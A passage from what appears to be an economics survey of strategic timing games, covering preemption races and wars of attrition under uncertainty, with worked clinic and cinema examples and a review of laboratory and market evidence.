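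Park and Smith find generally that a rush ends a phase of attrition earlier than it would end on its own. The listeners' contest also has an equilibrium in which all three call immediately and each expects a prize of 3.3 with no waiting costs, so the payoffs alone do not determine whether the rush comes at the start or after a delay. In a large population, G is the share that has already moved, and the same calculation applies if the reward depends on that share in the same way. In 2017, Anderson, Smith and Park studied delays and rushes into a market, using a model with so many players that no single player affects the outcome.

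## Adjusting the prediction for uncertain returns and hidden rivals

The clinics in Example A know from the start what a scanner will cost and earn in every future year, so each can work out when the race will begin. If demand grows at random, neither can reliably predict the date, but a clinic can choose a level of demand and buy when demand first reaches it. A clinic may also not know whether the scanner will work, or whether the other clinic is able to buy one.

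### From dates to thresholds

In Example F the scanner's price stays at 200. A clinic earns 10x a year while it has the only scanner, and each clinic earns 4x once both have one, where x is the level of demand. Demand starts at 1 and follows a geometric Brownian motion, the standard model of a quantity that grows by random percentages:

dx = μx dt + σx dB

Here μ is the average growth rate, 10 per cent a year, σ is the volatility (roughly the size of a typical random change in a year), and dB is a random shock that averages zero. The discount rate r is 20 per cent. With σ at zero, the model is Example A with every amount measured relative to the scanner's falling price. Demand then reaches 2.5 in year 9.2 and 10 in year 23.0, the two purchase dates in Example A. Steg uses the same conversion to compare random models with Fudenberg and Tirole's.

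The solution again starts with the follower. At demand x, a second scanner brings in income worth 4x/(r − μ), or 40x, so buying breaks even at x = 5. But a clinic that buys gives up the option to wait and see whether demand falls before it spends 200. The follower therefore holds out for more than break-even:

x_F = [β/(β − 1)] × (r − μ) × I / (π₁(2) − π₀(1))

The π terms are the yearly profits when x is 1, I is the price of the scanner, and β is the number above 1 that solves ½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0. Higher volatility lowers β, which raises the threshold.

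A dollar received when demand first reaches x_F is worth (x/x_F)^β now. The payoffs from leading and following, if the first purchase comes at demand x, are therefore:

L(x) = π₁(1)x/(r − μ) − I − (x/x_F)^β × (π₁(1) − π₁(2))x_F/(r − μ)

F(x) = π₀(1)x/(r − μ) + (x/x_F)^β × [(π₁(2) − π₀(1))x_F/(r − μ) − I]

The last term in L is the income the leader loses when the follower arrives. The leader buys at the lowest level of demand at which L equals F, for the same reason as in the race to T1. In Example F this condition is

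100x − 200 = (100x_F − 200) × (x/x_F)^β

With volatility of 20 per cent, β is 1.74, the leader buys when demand reaches 2.80 and the follower when it reaches 11.7. The table compares these results with those for other volatilities. Payoffs are valued at the start, when demand is 1.

| Volatility | Leader buys at | A leader safe from preemption would buy at | Follower buys at | Payoff to each | Share of a safe leader's payoff lost in the race |
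|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 69% |
| 20% | 2.80 | 4.70 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 57% |
| 40% | 3.57 | 6.34 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 38% |

As volatility goes to zero, the thresholds approach 2.5 and 10, matching the deterministic answer. The multiplier β/(β − 1) falls to r/(r − μ), which is 2 here rather than 1 because growing demand is a reason to wait even without uncertainty.

Payoffs rise with volatility because the clinics benefit fully from high demand and can avoid buying when demand is low. The race costs the leader between 4.5 and 4.9 in every row, so rent dissipation hardly shrinks in money terms, although it falls as a share of the payoff.

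When clinics buy at demand thresholds, the purchase dates are uncertain. At 20 per cent volatility the first purchase comes after 12.9 years on average, later than in Example A, but there is a 42 per cent chance that it comes before year 9.2. An analyst can therefore infer little about whether the clinics raced from the date of a single purchase, and much more from the level of demand at each purchase.

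### What a chart of L and F leaves out

Steg finds that many papers argue incompletely for an equilibrium when they plot the leader's payoff L and the follower's payoff F against demand and look for where they cross. These papers often justify waiting on the grounds that following pays more than leading now, but a firm would still not want to wait if it expected the follower's payoff to fall. Steg closes this gap for models in which one firm's investment never helps the other. In these models, a firm can always plan to invest when it would have done so as a follower, and a rival that moves later hurts it for a shorter time. The follower's payoff therefore does not fall on average before the time when a follower would invest, and no firm invests while following is better.

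Papers also tend to check only games that start with low demand. Subgame perfection requires plans for high demand too, and those plans can differ from anything in the deterministic model. Suppose firm A can buy a technology for 200 and firm B for 260. Each earns 4x a year if neither or both have adopted, while a lone adopter earns 7.5x and its rival nothing. Growth, the discount rate and the 20 per cent volatility are as in Example F.

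Steg's formulas imply that both firms want to lead when demand is between 6.4 and 11.0. Suppose the technology becomes available when demand is 12. B does not want to lead, because A would follow at once. Without a threat from B, A would wait until demand reached 13.4. But if demand fell to 11.0, B would be ready to buy, and A would have to buy when its extra income of 38.5 a year did not cover the yearly interest of 40 on the price. To avoid this, A buys immediately if demand is above 11.6. In a market that only grows, demand never falls back into the range where both firms want to lead, so A has no such reason to buy early.

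### Why rivalry can lengthen the wait

Competition usually reduces the value of waiting. In Example F, if a second scanner earned nothing, the follower's payoff would be zero, so the leader would buy at x = 2, where it just breaks even, no matter how volatile demand was.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) shows that rivals can also wait longer than a firm with no rival would. In its model, two firms can each start a research project, and the first to make the discovery gets a patent whose value fluctuates at random. A project costs 1 to start and 0.4 a year to run, and it succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year. The interest rate is 5 per cent.

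| Volatility of the patent's value | Race: first firm starts at | Race: second firm starts at | Single firm starts at | Best joint start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.48 | 5.25 | 5.20 | 6.80, but not an equilibrium |
| 30% | 4.11 | 6.48 | 8.12 | 10.6 |

At the higher volatility, both firms can plan to wait until the patent is worth 10.6. Over a range of patent values, a firm that starts its project prompts its rival to start at once, so it is choosing when the race begins. Both do better if the race starts late, because two projects cost twice as much and only one can win. Joint waiting corresponds to late joint adoption in Example B, but with uncertain returns, and it eliminates rent dissipation.

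The extra delay depends on the firms choosing the equilibrium that is best for both, as Weeds assumes. The race that starts at 4.11 is also an equilibrium at the higher volatility, and a firm that distrusts its rival may start then. Weeds argues that preemption is less dangerous here than in most races because starting first does not guarantee the discovery. A firm that immediately copies its rival loses almost nothing.

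### Why more uncertainty can hasten the leader

A firm that chooses its own best threshold waits longer when volatility rises. The leader in a race instead buys where the payoff from leading, L, equals the payoff from following, F. Higher volatility can raise either payoff more than the other, so it can make the leader buy earlier or later.

Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, find that the leader's threshold falls as volatility rises if the follower's investment raises the leader's profit by enough. The condition is βδ_L > 1 + δ_F, where δ_L is the proportional change in the leader's profit when the follower invests and 1 + δ_F is the follower's profit as a share of what a lone investor earns.

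Two shops are each deciding when to open on a quiet street. Opening costs 100, the interest rate is 5 per cent and demand has no trend. A lone shop earns x a year. When a second shop opens, more customers visit the street, so the first shop earns 1.5x and the second earns 0.5x. With almost no volatility in demand, the first shop opens when x reaches 5, which just covers the interest on its opening cost. At 20 per cent volatility, it opens at 4.74, before it can cover that interest, and the second shop's threshold rises from 10 to 18.6. The first shop accepts early losses because volatility makes the second shop's eventual arrival more valuable to it.

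The effect is modest even in this favourable case, and it disappears when the second firm takes customers from the first. In Example F, a second scanner cuts the leader's income by 60 per cent, so uncertainty delays the leader. Mason and Weeds also show that higher volatility can bring the first investment forward by switching the firms between investing one after the other and investing together.

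Using L = F to find the first move can also remove a shared loss from the calculation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence in which a disaster would hurt leader and follower equally, so its cost cancels and does not affect the threshold. The algebra is right if the risk is the same whoever deploys first, but the comparison omits what both sides get if neither deploys. When leading and following both have negative payoffs, both sides do better if neither deploys.

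### Learning from the leader

Uncertainty creates a second-mover advantage when the first purchase shows whether a technology works. Hoppe modelled this advantage in a 2000 paper, which Mason and Weeds contrast with their own for that reason.

A version of Example A shows the mechanism. The price of the scanner again falls by 10 per cent a year and demand is constant, but the scanner works only with probability p. If it fails, the first buyer loses its money and the other clinic never buys. If it works, the other clinic buys in year 23.0 as before. The payoffs are then:

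L(t) = p(100x − 6) − 200x²

F(t) = 2p

Here x is again the value today of a dollar received at date t. The leader pays whether or not the scanner works, but the follower pays only if it works. A success probability of p therefore affects who gains in the same way as letting the follower pay a fraction p of the price, as in Example D, so the clinics race only if p is above 0.64.

| Chance that the scanner works | First purchase | Leader expects | Follower expects | Leader's loss from preemption |
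|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | year 9.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 80% | year 12.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 64% | year 18.3 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 60% | year 19.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 50% | year 30.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

Doubt about the technology thus removes the rent dissipation caused by moving too early, but the clinics may waste just as much by waiting if neither volunteers to test the scanner. As in Example D, a small change can also have a large effect. When p drops from 58 to 56 per cent, the first purchase moves from year 19.3 to year 28.8.

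The calculation assumes that the result becomes public at once, but a delay would often make no difference. At p = 60 per cent the follower does not plan to buy until four years after the leader, so it can wait up to four years to learn whether the scanner works.

### When the second entrant pays less and demand is random

*Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) models two firms that can enter a new market where demand is random and the second entrant pays less to enter. The market's total profit, X, follows a geometric Brownian motion. The leader collects all of X until the follower enters, and then they share it equally. If the follower saves enough on the entry cost, both firms would rather follow than lead at any level of demand.

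Dai and colleagues solve this game in two steps. A solver first finds when a firm that was certain to lead would enter, taking into account when the follower will arrive. Below that threshold neither firm enters. Above it, each firm enters at the hazard rate that makes the other indifferent between entering and waiting:

λ = (X/2 − rK_L) / (K_L − K_F)

K_L and K_F are the leader's and follower's entry costs. The numerator is the profit a firm gives up each year by waiting, net of interest on its entry cost, and the denominator is what it saves by entering second. The formula applies when demand is high enough for the follower to enter immediately after the leader.

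*Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, the later version of the paper, calculates the delays with an interest rate of 4 per cent, demand growth of 2 per cent and volatility of 10 per cent. The leader pays 0.8 and the follower 0.5. Random entry begins when X reaches 0.0776. At X = 0.08, the chance that a firm enters is only 4.2 per cent within a year and 18.7 per cent within four years. If the firms knew which of them would lead, that firm would enter at once.

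So rent dissipation takes the form of delay here and does not shrink. With entry costs of 1 and 0.5 and low initial demand, the two firms together lose 39 per cent of what they could earn by cooperating. They lose 27.7 per cent even if everyone knows who will lead, because the leader expects no time alone in the market and waits for twice the demand a monopolist would need.

When the cost gap is smaller, entry can become less likely as demand rises. The table uses a follower's cost of 0.5 throughout.

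| Leader's cost | What the firms do as demand rises |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Wait until 0.078, then enter at random |
| 0.7 | Wait until 0.034, enter at random until 0.039, wait until 0.069, then enter at random |
| 0.64 | Wait until 0.027, race until 0.036, enter at random until 0.041, wait until 0.064, then enter at random |

The second wait occurs because the follower enters when X reaches 0.0485. At X = 0.036 a leader can expect some time alone, which makes entry worth its higher cost. Near 0.0485 a leader would have almost no time alone, and half the market is not yet large enough to justify leading. Both firms then prefer to wait for demand to rise or for the other to enter.

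Firms may enter less in a stronger market because demand lies between the two ranges in which leading is worthwhile. An analyst might mistake this for poor information or irrational caution. But the pattern depends on the size of the cost gap. In the case with the long delays, where the leader pays 0.8, the entry rate rises steadily with demand.

### Doubt about the rival

The race to T1 also assumes that each clinic knows its rival can buy first. In 1992 Hendricks studied firms that are unsure of each other's ability to innovate. In Example A, suppose each clinic thinks its rival can buy first with probability q. Otherwise the rival can only copy another clinic's purchase, perhaps because it has no engineers who could install a new type of machine.

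A clinic that can lead now has a reason to wait, since its rival may be no threat. But it cannot safely plan to wait until year 13.9, because a capable rival would buy just before then. In equilibrium, capable clinics buy at random dates, starting at some date t₀ and finishing by year 13.9. At every date the overall chance of a purchase by the rival follows the indifference formula h = L′/(L − F). Since F is constant at 2, the chance that a clinic of unknown ability has not bought by date t is

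(L(t₀) − 2) / (L(t) − 2)

By year 13.9, only a clinic that cannot lead will still be waiting, so this chance must equal 1 − q. L is 6.5 in that year, which gives

L(t₀) = 2 + 4.5 × (1 − q)

A capable clinic is indifferent among all the dates at which it might buy, so L(t₀) is also its expected payoff.

| Chance that the rival can lead | Earliest purchase | Expected payoff of a capable clinic |
|---|---|---|
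| 100% | year 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 90% | year 9.4 | 2.45 |
| 50% | year 10.3 | 4.25 |
| 10% | year 12.1 | 6.05 |
| 0% | year 13.9 | 6.5 |

Rent dissipation falls in direct proportion to the chance that the rival cannot lead. If that chance is 10 per cent, a capable clinic keeps 10 per cent of the 4.5 that it would otherwise lose in the race. A clinic that delays also leads its rival to doubt that it can lead. If q starts at 90 per cent, a clinic that has seen no purchase by year 12 puts the chance that its rival can lead at only 12 per cent. Each capable clinic therefore gains from hiding its ability, and a regulator that published the clinics' technical qualifications would make them race harder.

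Small doubts have little effect on the date of the first purchase. When both clinics can actually lead and q is 90 per cent, the median date is year 9.4, which an observer could hardly distinguish from a purchase at T1. When q is 50 per cent, the median is year 10.6, still more than three years before a leader with no rival would buy.

### Rivals and progress that stay secret

In Bobtcheff and Mariotti's 2012 model, rivals appear at random times that nobody else observes. A player learns that it has a competitor only when the competitor moves, which ends the game. The pressure to move does not grow steadily over time, because although a new competitor may have appeared since yesterday, one that appeared long ago would probably have moved already. Bobtcheff and Mariotti found that private information tends to reduce rent dissipation, as in the clinic example.

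Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) studied races in which firms keep their progress secret. Each firm improves an invention at random and can end the race at any time by claiming the prize, for instance by filing for a patent. Because rivals can't see each other's progress, the race lasts longer on average than it would if progress were public, so firms lose less value by patenting early. It can still end sooner than the firms would choose if they cooperated. The benefit to society is less clear, because secrecy also delays publication of the invention.

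Firms may also be slow to notice a rival's purchase, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each detects the other's move after a random delay. The effect is easier to calculate with a fixed delay. If each clinic takes a year to notice its rival's scanner, buying a few days before the rival no longer preempts it, because the rival will still buy on the date it had planned. To change the rival's plan, a clinic has to buy at least a year before that date.

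In Example A, this allows an equilibrium in which one clinic buys in year 10.2 and the other plans to buy a year later if it has noticed no purchase by then. The second clinic could deter the first only by buying before T1, which would earn it less than 2. The first clinic cannot wait past year 10.2, because its rival would then buy before noticing the first clinic's purchase. The leader earns 4.0 and the follower 2, so a one-year delay in detection saves the leader almost half of the 4.5 it would lose in the benchmark race.

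A delay of 4.7 years restores all of it. The dates 13.9 and 23.0 from the game with fixed orders are then an equilibrium again, because a clinic that wanted to preempt the leader would have to buy before T1. Unlike visible purchases, hidden ones carry the risk that both clinics buy before either notices the other, if they have no shared expectation about who will lead. Each would then pay a leader's price for a follower's income.

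## Checking the predictions against experiments and markets

A preemption race should produce an early first move and equal payoffs. A war of attrition should produce delay and, if the players randomise, a rate of giving up that a researcher can calculate from the cost of waiting and the gain from winning. Testing each prediction means comparing what happened with something nobody can look up, such as when a clinic with no rival would have bought.

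### What profits and dates cannot show

Comparing the profits of early and late adopters does not reveal a first-mover advantage in a race between equals, because competition to lead has already used it up. In Example A, the leader's income from scans is worth 34 at date 0 and its scanner costs 32, while the follower's income is worth 4 and its scanner costs 2. Both earn a profit of 2, but a clinic that could lead without fear of preemption would earn 6.5. A researcher who left out the price of the scanner would overstate the advantage, crediting the leader with 30 more than the follower.

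Unequal profits don't rule out a race either, because a clinic with lower costs can earn more than its rival even when the fear that the rival will buy first determines when it buys.

Purchase dates are just as hard to interpret. In Example A, a clinic that expects to earn 10 a year while it is alone buys at a price of 80 because it is racing a rival. A clinic with no rival would buy at the same price if it expected to earn 16 a year, since waiting a year would save 20 per cent of 80, which is 16. An early purchase is therefore evidence of preemption only if the researcher has independent information about profits.

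A falling rate of giving up is hard to interpret because it can have more than one explanation. Suppose half of all contests between rinks end at a constant rate of 0.3 a year and half at 0.1. A researcher who cannot tell the two groups apart will see the overall rate fall from 0.2 at the start to about 0.15 after five years, because most of the quick contests have ended by then. Models in which each firm knows only its own costs also predict a falling rate, because the firms that remain are the ones with the most to gain.

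### Races in the laboratory

Experimenters choose the payoffs, so they can calculate when a player without rivals should move. In *Preemption Games* (2008, published 2010), Anderson, Friedman and Oprea had 72 students race to invest. The value of an investment started at 50 and moved up or down by 3 per cent five times a second, rising on average, until it vanished at a random moment. Each student had a private cost of investing between 50 and 80. In the competitive rounds, the first of three students to invest earned the current value minus the cost, and the other two earned nothing. Each student played ten rounds alone, 25 in groups of three that changed every round, and ten more alone.

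The students learned whether a rival had invested only after the round ended. This does not change the best plan, because a plan to invest matters only if nobody has invested yet.

The experiment had two settings, one of which made waiting more valuable. The table applies the formulas in *Preemption Games* to three costs.

| Investor's cost | Alone, first setting: invest at | Alone, second setting: invest at | Against two rivals: invest at about |
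|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 90 | 60 |
| 65 | 98 | 117 | 70 |
| 80 | 120 | 144 | 80 |

Against rivals, the threshold in either setting is close to two thirds of the investor's own cost plus one third of the highest possible cost. Investors keep some profit only because their costs are private. A student with the highest possible cost, 80, is sure to face rivals with lower costs and should invest as soon as the investment breaks even.

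As predicted, students invested at lower values when they faced rivals. The median student invested at about 80 in the first setting and 87 in the second when playing alone, but at 66 or 67 in both against rivals. The student with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time and the one with the highest cost less than 5 per cent. When the student with the second-lowest cost beat the one with the lowest, their costs typically differed by only 2.5 points, compared with an average gap of 7.5.

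Students playing alone also invested well before the theoretical threshold, so their early investment when racing was partly due to impatience. Comparing the racing students with the formula, instead of with the same students playing alone, would have overstated the effect of preemption.

The theory did less well at predicting markups. An investor's markup over cost should fall by about 1 point for every 3 points of extra cost, but most students seem to have added roughly the same amount whatever their cost. Anderson and colleagues calculated that a well-chosen constant markup loses less than a cent a round, so the students had little reason to find the exact solution. When the researchers gave more weight to rounds with more money at stake, falling markups fitted the data about as well as constant ones.

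The students moved away from equilibrium as they gained practice. Their average markups began at 7.1 and 7.8 points in the two settings, almost exactly the equilibrium for players who all use a constant markup. The fitted trends imply that the markups had dropped to about 4.4 and 2.7 points by the last competitive round. So the students dissipated more rent than the theory predicts, and the excess grew over time.

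Because the losers got nothing, we can learn little from this experiment about rent equalisation in markets where second place is worth having. In an older experiment, which Hendricks discusses, both players could gain from waiting. McKelvey and Palfrey had pairs of people play the centipede game, in which the pot grows as play continues. Hendricks calls it essentially the adoption game played in steps. The theory predicts that the first player will end the game at once, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games, or fewer than 6 per cent.

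McKelvey and Palfrey could explain the results very well by assuming that players saw a small chance of facing an altruist who never moves first. Hendricks's model of doubtful rivals works the same way, and in it a small doubt can cause a long delay. Suppose L and F both rise in a straight line from the preemption date until L peaks, with slopes a and b respectively, and let q be the chance that the rival never leads. Players wait for a share of that period equal to q raised to the power (a − b)/a. If F is flat, as in Example A, a 5 per cent doubt delays the start of the race by 5 per cent of the period. If F rises four fifths as fast as L, the same doubt delays it by 55 per cent.

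The benchmark is therefore least reliable where waiting raises the follower's payoff as well as the leader's. The centipede results do not show whether players suspected their opponents of altruism or did not reason backwards through the whole game.

### Waiting contests in the laboratory

*War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010; published 2013) tested Fudenberg and Tirole's theory of exit, in which each firm knows only its own cost. Nearly 200 students played 20 rounds each against changing partners. Two firms sharing a market took in 100 points a second each, and a firm left alone took in 400. Each firm paid a private cost per second until it left. Each round had a 1 per cent chance of ending every second, which served as a discount rate.

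Costs ranged from 95 to 405 in half of the sessions and from 40 to 460 in the other half. A firm with a cost below 100 makes money even in a shared market and never needs to leave. The experiment therefore includes the type of firm that is necessary for a single equilibrium in the theory.

Take a firm with a cost of 250. It loses 150 a second while it shares the market. If its rival leaves, it gains 150 a second for 100 seconds on average, or 15,000. It should therefore leave when the chance of the rival leaving falls to 1 per cent a second. Solving the equation in *War of Attrition* gives the following exit times:

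| Private cost per second | Leave after, costs 95 to 405 | Leave after, costs 40 to 460 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87 seconds | 63 seconds |
| 250 | 30 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 300 | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |

Firms leave sooner in sessions where costs can be as low as 40, because about 14 per cent of rivals in those sessions will never leave, compared with under 2 per cent in the others.

The students left close to these times. In the second half of each session, the median gap between actual and predicted exit times was zero, and median earnings matched equilibrium earnings. Contests were also shorter in the sessions with the wider range of costs, as the theory predicts. The higher-cost firm left first in 76 per cent of pairs and the lower-cost firm in 18 per cent; in the rest, the round ended before either left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost firm almost always left first.

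The order of exit is weaker evidence than the timing, since any rule of thumb that makes firms with higher costs leave sooner would produce the same order. Oprea and colleagues also tested whether people leave earlier when staying means losing money they already have than when it means missing out on earnings elsewhere. They found no difference, although experiments on individual choice often find one.

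Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, found that players give up too early. Their 282 subjects in Mannheim competed in pairs for a prize worth 100, and each paid a private cost for every second the contest lasted. When costs ranged from 2.2 to 4.4 a second, a subject with a cost of 3.3 should have held out for 18 seconds and spent 61.

In Hörisch and Kirchkamp's experiments, subjects who watched a clock and chose when to stop held out for about 18 per cent less time than the equilibrium predicts. The total amount of fighting, measured as the revenue of an equivalent auction, was 21 per cent below the prediction. Subjects who had to name their limit in advance bid about 8 per cent too little, a gap that could be due to chance. Behaviour did not change with experience. Subjects who faced the same partner for six rounds gave up no sooner than those who met a new one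 each time, so secret cooperation is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall.

Risk aversion could explain part of the shortfall, because Hörisch and Kirchkamp show that risk-averse players should give up sooner. But it cannot explain why the clock made a difference, since naming a limit and stopping a clock are strategically equivalent for two players. They say they do not know why the clock mattered.

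The theory also makes a less definite prediction for the Mannheim contest than for the other experiment. Every player in the Mannheim contest loses money by fighting, and Oprea and colleagues point out that such games have a continuum of equilibria. Players who exited early may have responded to their incentives but failed to coordinate on the symmetric equilibrium.

A 2004 experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman tested a claim that the other two experiments do not, that a contest between players who know each other's costs ends at once. In each group of three, one player had to volunteer for a costly task, and in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium a particular player volunteers immediately. According to Oprea and colleagues, that player volunteered only 41 per cent of the time, not much more than the third expected if the volunteer were picked at random. Models in which the weaker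 firm leaves on the first day should therefore carry less weight.

### Races in markets

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually estimate firms' payoffs from their behaviour and then calculate what the firms would have done without the threat of preemption. Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, applied this approach to American hospitals buying magnetic resonance imaging scanners. The hospitals differed in demand, number of competitors and adoption date, and Schmidt-Dengler used these differences to infer the profits and costs that would make each adoption date a best choice in a timing game.

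Competition can change adoption dates through business stealing and preemption. Business stealing occurs when a hospital that buys a scanner takes patients from its rivals and ignores their loss. The hospital may also buy early to keep a rival from buying first, which is preemption.

In Example A, the clinics lose 4 to business stealing even with fixed dates, and a further 4.5 to preemption once they can respond to each other.

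For the hospitals, Schmidt-Dengler found that competition changed adoption dates and profits substantially, mostly through business stealing. Preemption, which drives the first purchase to T1, had a smaller effect. This split depends on the estimated model, because nobody observed how these hospitals would behave if they could commit to adoption dates. If towns with many hospitals also had features missing from the data, such as more specialist doctors, the estimated effects of competition could include the effects of those features.

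In *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024) found a way to detect preemption among American drive-in cinemas between 1945 and 1957 before estimating any model. Entry costs were falling and the business was improving, so owners had a reason to wait, but opening early might deter a rival. A threat of entry leaves no record, so a county with a single cinema may be one where the owner kept a rival out or one that no rival ever wanted to enter.

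The test uses differences in market size. In a small county, no second cinema would be profitable, so the first owner has nobody to deter. A large county will attract several cinemas whatever the first owner does. An early entrant can change a rival's decision only in a mid-sized county. If owners cared only about ordinary profits, entry should have come earlier in larger counties. Preemption adds extra early entry in mid-sized ones.

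Gil and colleagues measured market size by the share of warm days in each county, because they needed a measure that did not also affect the cost of entry. Drive-ins closed when it was cold, and the land had few other uses out of season, so a county with more warm days offered more potential revenue. The share of warm days averaged a third and ranged from 6 to 81 per cent across 2,713 counties. A drive-in had opened in about 15 per cent of these counties before 1950, and in 74 per cent by 1957.

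The eventual number of cinemas rose steadily with the share of warm days, but the chance of an entry before 1950 did not, which is the pattern preemption should produce. Gil and colleagues allowed for income, population density, car ownership and competition from television and indoor cinemas. An unmeasured advantage of counties with moderate weather could still explain this pattern, but only if it sped up early entry there without similarly raising the final number of cinemas.

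They then estimated a full entry game and compared it with one in which the owners could commit to their plans. Preemption raised the number of early entrants in mid-sized markets by up to 50 per cent in the 2024 draft, and by up to 40 per cent in the published version, *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, in the *RAND Journal of Economics*. It raised entry costs by 5 per cent and lowered the firms' expected value by 1 per cent, but did not change the number of cinemas in the long run.

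This matches the benchmark in Example A, where the threat of preemption also moves the first purchase forward without changing how many clinics eventually buy. But the clinics lose more than half of what they would earn with fixed dates, while the drive-in owners lost about 1%. A race can shift many entry dates and still reduce firms' profits only slightly if moving early costs little.

### Waiting in markets

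Takahashi estimated how long American cinemas stayed open as television spread. The data cover 9,768 indoor cinemas in 2,606 counties from 1949 to 1955, by which time about 19 per cent had closed. Cinemas then had one screen and mostly fixed costs, so an owner could not shrink the business and had to either stay open or close.

Over the period, 9.5 per cent of cinemas closed in counties that began with one, 13.7 per cent in counties that began with two and 15.1 per cent in counties that began with three. These figures seem to contradict the theory that cinemas delay closing in the hope of outlasting their rivals, but a cinema that shares its market earns less to begin with. To measure the delay, the researcher has to estimate when the cinema would have closed without that hope.

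Takahashi used the number of cinemas in each county in 1949 to estimate how much competition cuts profits. Closures in counties with a single cinema, where the owner had nobody to outlast, show how fast television reduced demand. Together these estimates imply when cinemas in shared markets should have closed, and Takahashi attributed the remaining gap between those dates and the actual closures to strategic delay.

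In the markets where delay occurred, cinemas closed an average of 2.7 years later than they would have under a plan that maximised their joint profits. Only about five weeks of this delay, or 3.7 per cent, came from owners keeping a loss-making cinema open because they did not know how strong their rivals were, and the rest involved no losses.

Suppose two cinemas each earn 3 a year while both are open, either would earn 5 alone, and either owner could earn 2 in another business. The two owners together would earn 7 if one closed and 6 if both stayed open. Neither closes, because 3 is more than 2 and the benefit of closing goes to the rival. The same business stealing that hastens entry therefore delays exit.

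In the median market, the total delay cost the cinemas 4.9 per cent of their profits, of which uncertainty about rivals accounted for only 0.2 percentage points. The rinks in Example C, however, lose the whole value of the prize when they randomise. One reason for the difference is that demand for cinemas kept falling, which made holding out increasingly expensive. When Takahashi simulated two-cinema markets with television ownership frozen at its initial level, the delay caused by uncertainty rose from 0.15 years to 1.84 years. A long war of attrition is therefore more likely in a stable market with too many firms than in a collapsing one.

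The customers did not necessarily lose, since delayed closures left them with more cinemas to choose from.

The estimated model fits small markets best. It predicts the exact number of closures in 83 per cent of counties with one cinema, 59 per cent of those with two or three, and 23 per cent of those with more than five. In about three quarters of the counties with at least two closures, the first two happened less than two years apart. The theory predicts some of this bunching, because uncertainty delays the first exit more than the last. But a local slump that the data do not record would also close several cinemas at once, and Takahashi's model allows for such slumps.

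In oil exploration, firms wait for information. *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) studies firms with leases in areas where nobody had yet drilled. A well on one tract helps to show whether there is oil under the next, so each firm would like its neighbour to drill first. Hendricks and Porter found that models in which firms decide separately described the timing of drilling better than models in which they coordinate. A firm with no neighbours might also delay drilling because it was pessimistic about its own tract, so the evidence for strategic waiting has to come from how firms respond to their neighbours.

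Décamps and colleagues suggest a test for publicly traded firms. If two identical firms randomise smoothly, each should be worth what it could get by selling its assets, and both share prices should stay flat throughout the contest. Décamps and colleagues doubt that real prices behave like this. In their equilibrium, which allows for unequal firms, the two share prices move in opposite directions until one firm leaves.

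Opposite movements in the two firms' share prices would not be enough to identify a war of attrition, because they would also appear if customers were drifting from one firm to the other. A more distinctive sign would be a ceiling on the share price of the firm waiting for its rival to leave. Each time market conditions reach the level at which the rival may leave, that price either falls back or, if the rival leaves, jumps to the firm's value as a monopoly.
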